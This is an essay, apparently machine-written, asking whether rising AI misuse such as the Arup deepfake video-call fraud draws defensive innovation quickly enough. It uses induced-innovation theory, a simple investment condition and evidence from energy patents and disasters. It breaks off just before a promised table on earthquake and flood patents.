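# Does Rising AI Misuse Lead to Defensive Innovation Quickly Enough?

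## The question, the three kinds of defence and the theory of induced innovation

Induced innovation is invention directed by changes in prices, costs or risks towards saving on whatever has become more expensive or risky. Firms look for labour-saving machines when wages rise and for more efficient engines when fuel prices rise. Economists have studied the effect since the 1930s, mostly in farming, manufacturing and energy. AI misuse, the deliberate use of an AI system to harm others, raises a newer kind of risk, that of trusting a face, a voice or an account. If the same mechanism works there, growing misuse should draw money and talent into protective tools. Whether this happens soon enough is a separate question, because tools that come into use after a wave of fraud has ended can't protect its victims.

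### A video call in Hong Kong

In January 2024 a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering and design firm, sent about HK$200 million (US$25.6 million) to criminals. The fullest official account is the Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to a legislator in June 2024 that does not name the firm. The fraud began with a phishing email that posed as a message from the chief financial officer in the United Kingdom and invited the employee to a group video conference about confidential transactions. A police superintendent said that fraudsters had impersonated everyone on the call except the victim, using fakes built from public video and audio on YouTube (Hong Kong Free Press, 2024).

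The police believe that the gang recorded the meeting in advance, so nobody on the screen could have answered a question. The fake finance chief gave instructions, ended the meeting on a pretext and continued by instant message. The Standard's *HKs first deepfake video conference scam involving HK200 million* reported that fifteen transfers to five local accounts followed within a week, and that there were also one-to-one video calls with Hong Kong staff. Those calls are hard to reconcile with a fully pre-recorded deception, and the published accounts do not resolve the discrepancy. Fortune (2024) reported in May, after Arup had been publicly named, that the employee was suspicious at first but put the suspicion aside.

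Rob Greig, Arup's chief information officer, called the episode "technology-enhanced social engineering" in the World Economic Forum's *‘This happens more frequently than people realize’* (2025). Nobody had broken into the company's systems. Out of curiosity, Greig then tried to fake a live video of himself with open-source software. The result was not very convincing, but it took him about 45 minutes and he needed no budget or specialist.

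Three kinds of defence bear on a fraud like this.

Provenance is a record of where a file came from and how it was changed, either attached to the file or retrievable from it. The best-known form is Content Credentials (C2PA), an open standard for cryptographically signed provenance records. A watermark serves a related purpose. It is a signal hidden in generated content that a matching tool can recognise. Neither would have helped much on the Arup call by itself, because criminals have no reason to label their own fakes and a missing record warns only people who expect one. If Arup's genuine meetings had always carried a signed record of origin, the employee might have hesitated when the fake call lacked one.

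Authentication means checking that a person, device or account is who or what it claims to be. The employee could have rung the finance chief on a number the company already held, and the Hong Kong police recommend such a call whenever a relative or friend asks for money by video or audio. This check works however good the fake is, because it doesn't rely on examining the fake. Some other forms of authentication examine faces, which makes them more exposed. Romero-Moreno, in *The enforced technical mandate* (2026), describes two tests that firms use in remote identity checks. One tests whether a live human, rather than a mask, is in front of the camera, and the other looks for synthetic video fed into the system behind the camera. Romero-Moreno argues that the first test becomes less useful as attackers switch to feeding in synthetic video.

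Detection means judging from the content itself whether AI generated or altered it. Software could have scanned the call. An employee can also make a crude check themselves. The police suggest asking the caller to turn their head and watching the picture for flaws, and a recording could not have responded to that request. Still, there would have been only a short time for detection, because the later payment instructions came as text messages, with no face to examine.

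On the published facts, at least one adequate defence existed in January 2024, and it required only a phone call. Diffusion, the spread of an existing tool among those who could use it, fell short. Most of the economic theory concerns the earlier step of making new tools, so it needs some adapting before it can explain much about a case like Arup's.

### From Hicks to directed technical change

The British economist John Hicks proposed in 1932 that when one input to production, such as labour or capital, becomes more expensive relative to others, this leads to inventions that use less of it. *Lessons From Patents* (Popp, 2003) traces the formal theory from Hicks through Ahmad, Kamien and Schwartz, and Binswanger.

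The theory met an early objection from W. E. G. Salter, who argued in 1960 that a firm gains as much from a pound saved on machinery as from a pound saved on wages, so high wages alone give it no reason to look for labour-saving inventions in particular. *The Simple Microeconomics of Induced Innovation* (Christian, 1993) summarises Ahmad's 1966 reply, which treats the techniques that a given research budget could reach as a menu. The firm picks the one with the lowest total cost, just as it does among existing techniques, and its choice shifts when prices shift. *Optimal "Induced" Technical Change* (Kamien and Schwartz, 1968) then works out the choice for a profit-maximising firm with a fixed research budget. The best choice depends on the firm's initial technology, relative input prices and the cost of obtaining each kind of technical change. That cost matters a good deal for defence, because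 a danger may be growing quickly and still attract little research if the research is expensive for what it yields.

Both treatments took the research budget as given. Binswanger (1974), in *A Microeconomic Approach to Induced Innovation*, let the firm choose its size. His model treats research like plant breeding, in which a breeder tries a number of seeds and keeps only the best. Each extra trial raises the expected best result, but by less than the one before. If possible improvements were spread evenly between zero and 10 per cent, for example, one trial would yield 5 per cent on average, while the best of four would yield 8 and the best of nine would yield 9. The firm adds trials until the expected saving from one more, which is the extra efficiency multiplied by the spending it applies to, equals the price of the trial.

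Under that rule, firms do more research when the bill or the scale of output is larger, and less when research is more expensive. A higher interest rate, or a shorter life for the plant that will incorporate the invention, also reduces research aimed at saving labour, because it lowers the present value of the future savings. No firm carries research as far as science would allow, because the last improvements would cost more than they return.

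Binswanger also found that Hicks's intuition holds only under certain conditions. In one numerical example, a firm has two lines of research that each save both labour and capital, but one saves relatively more labour. With capital cost fixed at 1, the labour bill rises from 1 to 2, then 4, then 6. The labour needed per unit of output falls by 41.7, 60.8, 69.8 and 72.3 per cent respectively, so the firm saves more labour each time, but by a shrinking increment. Labour savings exceed capital savings by 2.25 percentage points when the bill doubles, but by only 1.54 and then 0.96 points as it rises further, because the favoured line has run into diminishing returns. If the same pattern applied to misuse, rising losses would lead to more protection overall, but each further rise would add less, and research would not necessarily keep shifting towards the line that best fits the danger.

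Christian extended the analysis to any number of inputs and allowed one line of research to affect another. Higher demand for the product still raises total research spending. But Christian also found that when the price of an input rises, the firm's unit cost ends up higher and its profit lower than before, even after it has made every profitable adjustment to its research. Induced innovation therefore reduces the harm from a price rise but does not eliminate it, even in a model with no delays, uncertainty or opponents.

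The later theory of directed technical change adds market size as an influence on innovation. *Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2001) separates two forces. The price effect encourages inventions that serve scarce and therefore expensive inputs, while the market size effect encourages inventions that serve abundant ones, because more users will buy them. The strength of each effect depends on how easily users can swap one input for another. In fraud protection, the price effect corresponds to the loss that one victim wants to avoid, and the market size effect corresponds to the number of people who fear such a loss. A rare theft of $25 million makes protection very valuable to a few large firms. Many small thefts give each victim little reason to spend on protection, but together these victims may form the larger market.

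Innovation depends on existing knowledge as well as demand. Popp (1999), in *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, faulted the older theory for taking the stock of knowledge as given. Popp used the citations that new patents make to earlier ones to measure how useful that stock was, and found that both energy prices and usable knowledge had strong positive effects on energy patenting. In most of the energy fields that Popp examined, patenting peaked in the late 1970s although energy prices kept rising until 1981, which suggests that the easier ideas had been used up. Binswanger had already argued that research uses up the gains available to later research. In the hypothetical breeding example above, a firm that has already gained 9 per cent has at most 1 per cent left to gain until basic science widens the range.

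Past research can also make later research easier. In *Distorted Innovation* (Acemoglu, 2023), the number of new techniques in a field is proportional to S^(1/(1−δ)), where S is the number of scientists in it and δ, between 0 and 1, measures how much they help one another. Doubling the number of scientists doubles the number of new techniques if δ = 0 and quadruples it if δ = 0.5. Over time, this help creates path dependence, because a field that is ahead offers better prospects to the next researcher, who joins it and puts it further ahead. Each scientist treats the others' choices as given and doesn't take into account how their own work helps the rest.

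These two claims can both be true. Popp notes that each extra pound of research can yield less than the one before, while the knowledge it produces still benefits everyone who uses it. Which tendency is stronger in a given field is an empirical question.

Path dependence can put defence against misuse at a disadvantage. Research on generators, AI models that produce images, video, sound or text, follows their enormous legitimate market. Criminals get the improvements without paying for the research, as Greig's 45 minutes with open-source software suggest. Detection depends on what buyers of protection will spend. A detector may also stop working when fraudsters change their software, a problem with no close parallel in Hicks's theory, where an efficient furnace saves fuel for as long as it stands.

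### When research into a defence pays

A simple condition brings these strands together. Research into a protective tool pays if

q × D × a × T > C

where q is the chance that the research succeeds, D is what buyers would spend each year on such protection, a is the share of that spending which the inventor captures, T is the number of years before attackers defeat the tool, and C is the cost of the research. The supply of usable knowledge enters through q and C. Price and market size enter through D. Economists call a the appropriability of an invention, the share of its value that its inventor can collect. T plays the part that the life of the plant plays in Binswanger's model, with the difference that here an opponent is trying to shorten it.

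In this example, which uses invented figures, a project to develop a tool costs £15 million in research and has a 30 per cent chance of success. The market is worth £40 million a year, the inventor captures half of it, and the tool stays useful for four years. The expected return is 0.3 × £40m × 0.5 × 4 = £24 million, so the project goes ahead. If attackers need only two years to defeat the tool, the return falls to £12 million and the project is abandoned. The project breaks even if the tool stays useful for two and a half years.

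Rising misuse can move two of these terms in opposite directions. It frightens buyers into spending more, which raises D, but it also means more attackers with better software and more practice, which may shorten a defence's useful life, T. The return depends on the product of D and T, so a 50 per cent rise in spending does not make up for a halving of useful life.

| Illustrative case (q = 0.3, a = 0.5, C = £15m) | D per year | T | Expected return | Does it pay? |
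|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | £40m | 4 years | £24m | Yes |
| Attackers adapt faster | £40m | 2 years | £12m | No |
| Buyers spend half as much again, attackers adapt faster | £60m | 2 years | £18m | Yes, by a thinner margin |
| Same spending, attackers adapt faster still | £60m | 1 year | £9m | No |

In the third row, the market has grown by half, but the inventor's expected surplus has fallen from £9 million to £3 million. Research might therefore fall, although someone who saw only the growth in spending would expect it to rise.

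The condition makes the project look more profitable than it is. It ignores the cost of making and selling the tool, as well as interest, which matters to a firm that pays for research today and collects over several years. It also assumes that every buyer pays from the first day. If a quarter of them buy in the first year, half in the second and all of them from the third, four years bring in £16.5 million, barely more than the research cost, and two years bring in £4.5 million. Slow adoption and a short life for the tool therefore reduce revenue more together than either does alone. Binswanger assumed a decision-maker indifferent to risk, and noted that a cautious one would do less research and favour the safer line of research.

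The three kinds of defence probably differ most in a and T. A company can license a detector, so it may capture a fair share of the detector's value, but the detector relies on traces that the next generator may not leave. Romero-Moreno argues that newer video generators have already defeated methods that look for inconsistencies between frames. A rule that staff must ring back before they pay could last for decades, but nobody can own it. An open provenance standard may also last, but its value to each user depends on how many others adopt it, and most of that value goes to people other than those who paid for the design. If this is right, private research money will tend to go to the tools that become obsolete soonest, for reasons that have little to do with how well they protect people.

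### The lag, and what counts as quickly enough

A risk signal is an event, loss or figure that shows possible buyers and inventors that a danger has grown. A lag is the time between that signal and a given response. When the response is wide use of a new tool, the total lag has four parts: noticing the risk, doing the research, turning the result into a product, and spreading the product among users (diffusion).

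It takes time to notice a rise in misuse. The legislator whose question prompted the Hong Kong Government's account cited a study that had reportedly found a tenfold rise in deepfake scams in the city within a year. The police had kept separate figures only since 2023, and by the end of May 2024 had recorded three fraud cases, with losses of HK$200,000, about HK$200 million and nearly HK$4 million. An investor considering a detection company that summer could have drawn opposite conclusions from the two sources. Victims who keep quiet also make the scale of the problem harder to judge. Greig believed that such frauds happen more often than most people realise, and wanted companies to be more open about them.

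Research and product development are easier to date, because patents, papers and launches have recorded dates. But a patent is weak evidence of use. Popp's survey cites evidence that most patents have little commercial value, which suggests that few people adopt most patented inventions. When a technology does spread, its adoption usually follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then flat as the market fills.

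Popp describes two ways economists explain the slow start. In the epidemic model, people adopt a tool once they hear about it from other users, much as a disease passes from person to person. In the probit model, everybody may know about the tool, but it is worth its cost only to some, and others adopt it as it gets cheaper and better. Applied to Arup, the epidemic model would mean that staff had never learned to call back before paying, and the probit model would mean that the company had judged the delay and bother not worth it. Training would help in the first case but do little in the second.

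The four parts can overlap or be shortened. A tool that already exists needs no research and development. Inventors can also start before the damage arrives. In Binswanger's model, research responds to the whole stream of expected future costs, so a credible forecast of rising losses is enough to prompt it. In practice, inventors may not act on forecasts.

"Quickly enough" can mean two things. It can mean that a defence is in wide use before harm passes a stated level, in which case the verdict depends on the level chosen. It can also mean that a defence comes into wide use before attackers have made it obsolete.

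Suppose, again for illustration, that noticing, research and product development take a year each and diffusion takes three, so a tool is in wide use six years after the danger starts to grow. Yearly losses begin at £10 million and double each year, reaching a total of £630 million by the end of year six. If the stated level was £100 million, total losses passed it during year four, and the defence fails in the first sense. If the whole process had taken three years, losses would have totalled £70 million. When harm doubles each year, most of the damage comes late in the lag, so even a modest saving of time prevents much of it.

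If attackers defeat the tool at the end of year five, two years after it goes on sale, it becomes obsolete before it is widely used and fails in the second sense as well. If it lasted six years instead, it would give three years of broad protection, so it would succeed in the second sense but still fail in the first. Anyone judging whether defence keeps up therefore has to say which sense they mean. Otherwise, two people could disagree about the same history only because they are using different senses.

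### Markets left alone, or deliberate support

The case for leaving defence to the market is stronger than critics tend to allow. Firms that lose money to fraud want protection, and other firms can profit by supplying it, without anyone planning the process. Popp found that energy inventors responded quickly to incentives. Acemoglu describes a common view that the market is the best judge of where research should go once governments have given basic support, and he points to governments' many failed attempts to pick winning technologies. A ministry that had spent its whole deepfake defence budget on one type of detector might well have backed a method that the next generator defeated. In the probit model of diffusion, each firm buys a tool when it becomes worth the price to that firm, so even slow uptake may be sensible.

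Competition can also increase investment in safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one company that supplies a language model to several rival firms. The supplier decides how much to spend on making the model safer, then bargains with each firm over fees. The firms then add their own safety training and compete for customers. Accidents cost the firms money through lost reputation or penalties, and safety training reduces accidents with diminishing returns. In this setting, competition generally leads the firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from the others.

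In the same model, the supplier may instead invest too little in safety, because its work benefits every firm downstream but it recovers only part of that benefit through its fees. The result also covers a narrower range of harm than AI misuse causes. Tsoy deals with lower-impact errors, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, where the firms that invest are the firms that pay for the accident. When a criminal uses a cloned voice to defraud a stranger, those firms bear none of the loss unless a court, a regulator or public anger forces them to.

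The argument for deliberate support starts from that gap. Economists use the term "externality" for a cost that falls on people outside the decision that caused it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that private incentives to invest in safety weaken when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Its example is intimate images made without consent, where the victim suffers harms that the system's developer does not. It adds that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less careful rival. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but there is little evidence that these measures last. Because the people harmed are not the buyers, D in the investment condition can hardly move even when harm rises steeply.

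Romero-Moreno argues that private innovation cannot keep pace with deepfake fraud, and that governments must therefore mandate stronger identity checks and provenance. Part of the evidence is a count of 59 detection providers with average funding of £25 million each. This is weak support for so broad a claim, because the total is nearly £1.5 billion, and a young industry at the bottom of an S-shaped curve has few firms whether or not the market is failing. A mandate would speed up diffusion, which helps where a working tool already exists, but it could also lock buyers into a tool with a short life. Tsoy finds that minimum safety standards raise investment, but that strict ones cut profits, which may slow adoption or drive the supplier out of the market.

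Acemoglu takes a middle position, arguing that competing firms and scientists are best placed to experiment but that measurable distortions can misdirect their efforts. These distortions include unpriced harm and differences in markup, the margin between price and cost, which draw research towards high-margin products. Path dependence can then perpetuate an early mistake. To correct for harm and markup, officials need to estimate what the harm costs and who currently avoids paying for it, but they don't need to know which invention will work. That seems the most defensible of the three positions for fraud against companies, where losses are financial. It is harder to apply to intimate-image abuse, where much of the harm is never recorded as a financial loss. It also offers no remedy when T is too short, because a subsidy can make a tool that lasts two years profitable to invent but can't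 make it last longer.

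## Energy prices and patents: how strongly and how fast inventors respond

Economists have tested induced innovation most thoroughly in energy. The oil shocks of the 1970s raised a price that every firm could see. American solar energy patents, counted by year of application, rose from 10 in 1972 to 36 in 1973, 104 in 1974 and 218 in 1975. Popp, who reports these counts in a 2003 survey, takes them as a sign that innovation responds quickly to incentives.

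But a jump in one field during one crisis could have many causes, and solar energy started from almost nothing. To judge how much and how soon inventors usually respond, economists need data from more fields and more years, and a way to separate the effect of prices from that of the supply of ideas.

### How Popp measured the response

Popp's full study, published in 2002 under the same title as the 1999 draft, used US patents from 1970 to 1994 and covered 11 technologies. Some supply energy, such as solar power and fuel cells, and others save it, such as heat pumps and waste heat recovery systems.

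Popp's outcome variable was each technology's share of all successful domestic patent applications in a year. He used a share rather than a count because Americans' overall readiness to patent changed considerably over the period. In the draft, he gives total domestic applications as 54,894 in 1971, 31,548 in 1985 and 59,032 in 1990. A technology with the same number of applications in 1971 and 1985 would have increased its share by 74 per cent because applications for other technologies fell. The drawback is that a share can rise without any extra invention in the field.

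Popp dated patents by when they were applied for, which is closer to when the research was done than the grant date is. The draft also excluded patents from foreign inventors, who respond to conditions outside the United States, and patents held by government agencies.

Popp used patent citations to measure the supply of usable knowledge. US applicants must list the earlier patents they know to be relevant, and a specialist examiner adds any that are missing and removes any that are irrelevant. Applicants have a reason not to pad the list, because each citation narrows what the new patent covers. Frequent citation is therefore a fair sign that later inventors found a patent useful. Popp used the probability of citation because a raw count also depends on how many later patents there were.

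Federal spending on energy research further complicated the analysis because it moved with energy prices. In the draft, Popp predicted this spending from earlier federal spending and the president's party, then used the prediction in place of the actual figure.

### The size of the response and its lag

The 2002 study estimated a long-run elasticity of 0.354, meaning that a lasting 1 per cent rise in energy prices eventually raises an energy technology's share of patents by about 0.35 per cent. A lasting doubling of the price multiplies the share by 2^0.354, or 1.28, so a technology's share would rise from 1 per cent of all applications to about 1.28 per cent. This response is much smaller than one might expect from the solar figures.

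To estimate the lag, Popp assumed that inventors predict future prices from past ones and give older years less weight:

P*(t) = P(t) + λP(t−1) + λ²P(t−2) + …

Here P* is the expected price, up to a constant scale, and P is the actual price in each year. The adjustment coefficient λ is estimated at 0.829, so each year's price has 82.9 per cent of the weight of the following year's. The current year's price has 17.1 per cent of the total weight. After a lasting price rise, the share of the full response reached by year n is 1 − 0.829^n, where year 1 is the year of the rise.

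The table shows this calculation for a doubling of the price. The last two columns apply the weights to the logarithm of the price, which keeps the elasticity constant.

| Year | Part of the full response reached if the price stays doubled | Rise in patent share if the price stays doubled | Rise in patent share if the price falls back after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 4% | 4% |
| 2 | 31% | 8% | 8% |
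| 3 | 43% | 11% | 7% |
| 5 | 61% | 16% | 4% |
| 10 | 85% | 23% | 2% |
| Eventually | 100% | 28% | 0% |

Popp swaps the mean and median lags, giving the mean as 3.71 years and the median as 4.86. A 2010 handbook chapter by Popp, Richard Newell and Adam Jaffe repeats the error. With these weights, the mean lag is λ/(1 − λ), or 0.829/0.171, which is about 4.85 years. The median is about 3.70 years, the point at which 0.829^n falls to one half. The mean is higher because distant years still carry a little weight.

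With the labels corrected, half of the response occurs in under four years instead of nearly five. Popp's conclusion that more than half occurs within five years holds either way.

This lag has two limits when applied elsewhere. It ends at the patent application, so it leaves out most of the time needed to develop a product and all of the time needed for the product to spread. It also can't show whether inventors were slow to believe the new price would last or slow to finish their research. Popp's equation attributes the whole delay to slowly changing beliefs, but laboratories that believed it at once and then took one to ten years to finish their projects would produce much the same curve.

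### Why patenting rose early and fell early

The first wave of solar patents came faster than new research could easily have produced it. The Arab oil embargo began in October 1973. Unless inventors filed most of that year's 36 applications in the last eleven weeks, interest in solar energy had already begun to grow before the embargo. Inventors filed 104 applications in 1974, but few could have started from nothing after the embargo and had something to patent within fourteen months. Many of them probably had an idea, or even a working device, that hadn't been worth the cost of a patent while oil was cheap. Patent counts alone can't prove this, but Popp's study of government funding for alternative energy research also suggests it. An extra million dollars led to one or two additional scientific publications, with lags of up to ten years after the funding. Because new research is this slow,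 a quick response depends on work that somebody has already done.

Inventors also use up the supply of half-finished ideas. Patenting peaked before energy prices started to fall, and Popp attributes this early peak to diminishing returns. The likelihood that later inventors would cite a new energy patent fell over time, so each year's patents gave the next year's inventors less to build on. In a 2006 article on the same citations, Popp found diminishing returns both within a single year and from one year to the next. Doing more research in one year therefore lowers what each project yields.

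Popp rejected the alternative explanation that politics had turned against energy research, because the decline began under President Carter, when political support for such research was at its highest.

Popp also tested whether a steady downward trend could replace citations as the measure of declining returns to research. With the trend, the estimated effect of energy prices turned negative, which would mean that expensive energy discourages energy research. The trend fails because returns don't fall steadily. They fall fastest when research is most intense, which is also when prices are high, and they can recover when better knowledge becomes available. An analyst who ignores this will mistake the exhaustion of ideas for a lack of response to prices.

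The elasticity figure of 28 per cent holds the quality of existing knowledge constant. In practice, the research that a price rise prompts lowers that quality, so the observed rise in patenting can be smaller and can end while the price is still high.

The last column of the table shows that the response is also weak when the price rise is temporary. If the price doubles for two years and then falls back, the patent share never rises by more than 8 per cent, and by the fifth year it is only 4 per cent above its starting point. This is reasonable, because a research project pays only if the high price lasts until the product is on sale. The handbook chapter gives the example of a firm planning research on fuel cells for cars. Popp and the co-authors argue that the price that matters to the firm is the price of carbon emissions expected a decade or more ahead, when the car might reach the market.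 Today's price matters mainly because it helps the firm predict that later price.

Governments can therefore encourage research by promising high prices in future, but firms have reason to doubt the promise. If the research succeeds and clean technology becomes cheap, the government may no longer need the high price, and a firm that expects this will invest less at the start.

### Evidence from appliances, other countries and individual inventors

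Popp's estimate is based on patents from one country. *The Induced Innovation Hypothesis and Energy-Saving Technological Change* (Newell, Jaffe and Stavins, 1998) instead examined how the efficiency of products on sale, including air conditioners and gas water heaters, changed over two decades. Rising energy prices since 1973 accounted for a quarter to a half of the improvement in average efficiency. Much of the rest would apparently have happened anyway. Prices affected the direction of innovation but not its overall rate.

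They also found that the response to prices grew substantially once manufacturers had to put energy labels on their products. Higher prices give buyers a reason to want an efficient heater, but buyers still need to be able to recognise one. Minimum efficiency standards also raised average efficiency. Part of the price effect came from manufacturers changing which models they sold from among those they already knew how to make, a change that would not show up in patent counts.

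Popp's work on energy use leads to a similar conclusion. Popp matched energy patents to 13 energy-intensive industries and estimated each industry's stock of knowledge, counting a patent for more as the invention spread and for less as it became outdated. When energy prices rose, new inventions accounted for about one third of the fall in energy consumption. The other two thirds came from firms using existing techniques to replace energy with other inputs. Most of the adjustment therefore needed no invention, which is somewhat reassuring where good defences against AI misuse already exist, as one did for Arup.

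*The Impact of Energy Prices on Green Innovation* (Ley, Stucki and Woerter, 2016) offers the most wide-ranging comparison. It covers ten manufacturing industries in 18 countries, which together produce more than 95 per cent of the world's patented inventions, from 1980 to 2009. It counts only inventions whose owners filed an international application, which is expensive, so many inventions that their owners considered of little value were excluded. When average energy prices over the previous five years were 10 per cent higher, industries produced 3.4 per cent more green inventions. That implies an elasticity of 0.34, very close to Popp's, although Popp measured a share of patents rather than a number of inventions. The ratio of green to other inventions rose by 4.8 per cent, more than the number of green inventions, which suggests that some of the new effort was diverted from other research.

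The agreement on 0.34 is less reassuring than it looks, because the estimate from Ley and colleagues varies with the method and the data. A simpler version of their analysis, which did not account for shocks to particular countries, found an effect of 0.14 or less that they could not distinguish from zero. About a third of their observations contained no green inventions, and when they dropped these, the estimate fell to 0.22 and was again not statistically significant. Two other methods gave 0.20 and 0.15. Adding coal to the measure of energy prices raised the estimate to 0.68, on a smaller sample. Doubling energy prices could therefore increase green inventions by anywhere from 11 to 60 per cent. Few of these estimates suggest that prices have no effect, but they give only weak support to a forecast that depends on a figure of 0.35.

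Two of their more detailed findings hold up better. The effect grew from 0.14 to 0.24 as the gap between price and invention lengthened from one year to five, which fits the gradual response that Popp found. The effect also varied by technology. It was 0.38 both for renewable energy and for a group made up mostly of energy storage and fuel cells, but it was not significant for a group dominated by carbon capture. Ley and colleagues suggest that the technologies in that last group were too immature to respond to demand and needed support for the underlying research. The effect varies by industry as well. They cite a study of car makers in which the elasticity of clean patents with respect to fuel prices was 0.97, nearly three times their own average for manufacturing.

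To study who does the extra inventing, Dugoua and Gerarden (2023) followed 948,570 individual energy inventors through the world's patent records in *Induced Innovation, Inventors, and the Energy Transition*. They used the price of natural gas as the incentive, because expensive gas makes solar, wind and nuclear power more competitive. Gas prices might rise for reasons that also affect research, so they made a second estimate from the American shale boom, which lowered gas prices in North America and kept them low relative to other regions. The two approaches gave broadly similar results.

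A 10 per cent rise in the gas price led inventors already active in clean electricity to produce about 5 per cent more clean inventions each. The number of people entering the field rose by up to 6 per cent, depending on the period and on where they came from. Dugoua and Gerarden estimated that raising the gas price to reflect climate damage of $51 per tonne of carbon dioxide would increase clean patenting by about a third in the medium run, mostly because existing clean inventors would patent more.

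In ordinary times, though, newcomers matter a great deal. About 55 per cent of clean inventions came from people who had not patented in the field before, and about a third from people with no earlier patent of any kind. These people seem to enter mainly for reasons other than the current gas price, and Dugoua and Gerarden call for more research into those reasons. Very few inventors patent in both clean and fossil-fuel technologies, and those who had worked on fossil fuels contributed little to the response. People who are already trained therefore have to meet a sudden rise in demand. If a field has few specialists when the danger appears, higher spending may at first raise their pay more than the number of inventions.

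A wider review supports the direction of these results. Popp, Michael Grubb and colleagues assessed more than 200 papers on energy innovation and found that stronger demand increased patenting in all but a few specific cases. They also found that technologies became cheaper as cumulative investment in them grew, and concluded that large-scale use was a main cause. If they are right, diffusion is the last step of innovation but also contributes to more of it, so a tool that few people use will improve slowly.

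### How a rule changed what engineers invented

Regulation can create demand too, and the way a rule is written affects what inventors produce. Popp showed this with scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from the exhaust of coal-fired power stations.

Before 1990, American rules required most new coal-fired plants to install a scrubber that removed 90 per cent of the sulphur dioxide, though plants with low enough emissions could meet a 70 per cent standard instead. Owners had to buy scrubbers whatever they cost, so they valued cheaper ones, but they gained nothing from exceeding the required removal rate. Engineers responded to these incentives. Popp found that the new patents of this period lowered operating costs but had no effect on the share of sulphur dioxide removed.

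The 1990 Clean Air Act replaced this approach with tradable permits. Power stations needed permits for their emissions, and the government issued few enough to force deeper cuts than the old rules had. Owners could choose how to make those cuts, and each extra tonne removed meant one permit fewer to buy or one more to sell. Under this system, the knowledge created each year raised scrubbers' removal efficiency by 1.71 per cent. In 1995, the first year of trading, power companies installed 11 new scrubbers that removed at least 95 per cent of the pollution. Raising removal from 90 to 95 per cent halves the pollution that escapes.

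Scrubber patenting was higher under the old mandate. Popp suggests this was because every affected firm had a reason to look for savings on the same device. Under permits, many firms switched to low-sulphur coal or bought permits instead, so only firms whose best option was a better scrubber had a reason to improve it. Fewer firms innovated, but their inventions did more for the environment, and once one firm knows how to build a 95 per cent scrubber, others can adopt the design. A researcher who only counted patents would have concluded that the 1990 reform damaged innovation.

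The same problem arises with technical standards. Popp and Myriam Grégoire-Zawilski studied interoperability standards for smart grids, which let equipment from different makers work together. On average, the standards reduced firms' patenting. The drop came from firms that had patented heavily, while new firms entered the field, and there was some evidence that the quality of inventions improved. A fall in patents after a standard is introduced could therefore be either good or bad.

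According to the handbook chapter, early theory favoured flexible rules such as taxes and permits over mandates, but later work found that the ranking depends on circumstances. One weakness of permits is that better scrubbers don't reduce total emissions below the level the government has set, because a plant that installs one can sell its spare permits to another plant, which can then use them. The scrubber case shows more firmly that engineers worked on whatever the rule rewarded. If a rule requires only that a safeguard be present, they have reason to make it cheaper but not more effective.

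### What patent counts miss

Patents cover only the inventions that people chose to disclose. A patent grants a temporary monopoly, but the inventor has to publish how the invention works, and many prefer to keep it secret. How often inventors make that choice differs between industries. Popp compares each field with itself over time, so these differences don't distort his measure as long as patenting habits change in the same way across fields. The measure becomes unreliable if a field grows more secretive as the danger increases. This is likely in security, because attackers can also use a published method to learn what they have to get round.

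Patent counts are an especially poor measure of invention in software. Developers often rely on secrecy, copyright or rapid updates for protection, and open-source programmers publish their code for anyone to use. A useful security program can therefore go through dozens of versions without producing a patent. Low patent counts are weak evidence that there is little invention in such a field, and a rise could mean only that firms are patenting more of their inventions.

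Research spending and patents don't always rise together. Popp describes a study of American industries by Jaffe and Palmer, which found that a 1 per cent rise in spending on pollution control came with a 0.15 per cent rise in research spending, but no matching rise in patents. This may be because Jaffe and Palmer counted all of an industry's patents, which would hide a change in the few that dealt with pollution. Studies of specific technologies usually find stronger effects.

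Patents vary enormously in quality. In the energy-intensive industries Popp examined, the median energy patent saved $14.5 million over the long run, against average research spending of $2.25 million per patent. For scrubbers, the figures were $6 million in savings across the industry and $1.5 million in research. These figures come from fields where large savings were likely, and Popp warns against applying them elsewhere. They show how much of an invention's value can go to people other than the inventor.

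Patent records also arrive late. Before November 2000, the US patent office kept applications secret until it granted them, and since then it has generally published them after 18 months. Dugoua and Gerarden, working with a database issued in spring 2022, found the records badly incomplete for any year after 2019. This delay matters little for a study of the 1970s, but a danger that changes every few months may have taken a different form by the time records of inventors' response to it are available.

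The most serious omission in patent data is whether inventions get used. Popp compared patents with the equipment that American coal-fired power stations had installed to control nitrogen oxides, and found that regulation influenced adoption far more than anything else did. Technical progress encouraged plants to adopt improvements to the combustion process. But they installed the newer equipment that cleans the exhaust after combustion only when they needed it to meet the strictest limits, even though it was already on the market.

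## Disasters and epidemics: does innovation wait for the damage?

People may know about the danger of an earthquake, flood or epidemic for decades before one event shows them how much harm it can do. AI misuse is closer to this pattern than to rising energy prices, which increase a firm's bills without any dramatic event, because a company can read about deepfake fraud for years before it loses any money. Research on disasters therefore helps to show whether inventors act on a general warning or only after the damage.

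### Patents after earthquakes and floods

Popp turned from energy prices to disasters in *Necessity as the Mother of Invention* (Miao and Popp, 2013), which compares disasters with patents in up to 30 countries over about 25 years. The study pairs earthquakes with quake-proof buildings and earthquake detection, floods with flood control, and droughts with drought-resistant crops. Miao and Popp expected a disaster to make people feel more at risk, which would raise demand for protection and give firms a reason to invent it. A strong earthquake in an empty region would have little such effect, so they measured disasters by deaths and economic losses instead of physical size.

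Deaths and losses are partly a result of past innovation as well as a possible cause of new innovation, because a country that has already invented good protection suffers less from the same earthquake. To deal with this, Miao and Popp used instruments, which are variables that shift the suspected cause but can affect the outcome only through that cause. The magnitude of an earthquake is a good candidate because no inventor can influence it. They predicted damage mainly from physical measures such as magnitude, rainfall and dryness, then checked whether patents followed the predicted damage. For earthquakes, the results were similar with and without instruments. Rainfall predicted flood deaths too poorly, so the estimate for flood deaths uses the raw death tolls.

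They estimate that 1,000 additional earthquake deaths raise patents on quake-proof buildings by 18.6 to 23.8 per cent over the following five years, and that 1,000 additional flood deaths raise flood-control patents by 88 per cent. Each figure is the sum of six yearly effects, so the 88 per cent means extra patents equal to about 88 per cent of one normal year's total, spread over six years. The average increase is about 15 per cent a year for flood control and 3 to 4 per cent for quake-proof buildings.

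The table gives the yearly estimates without instruments. Brackets mark those that are not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

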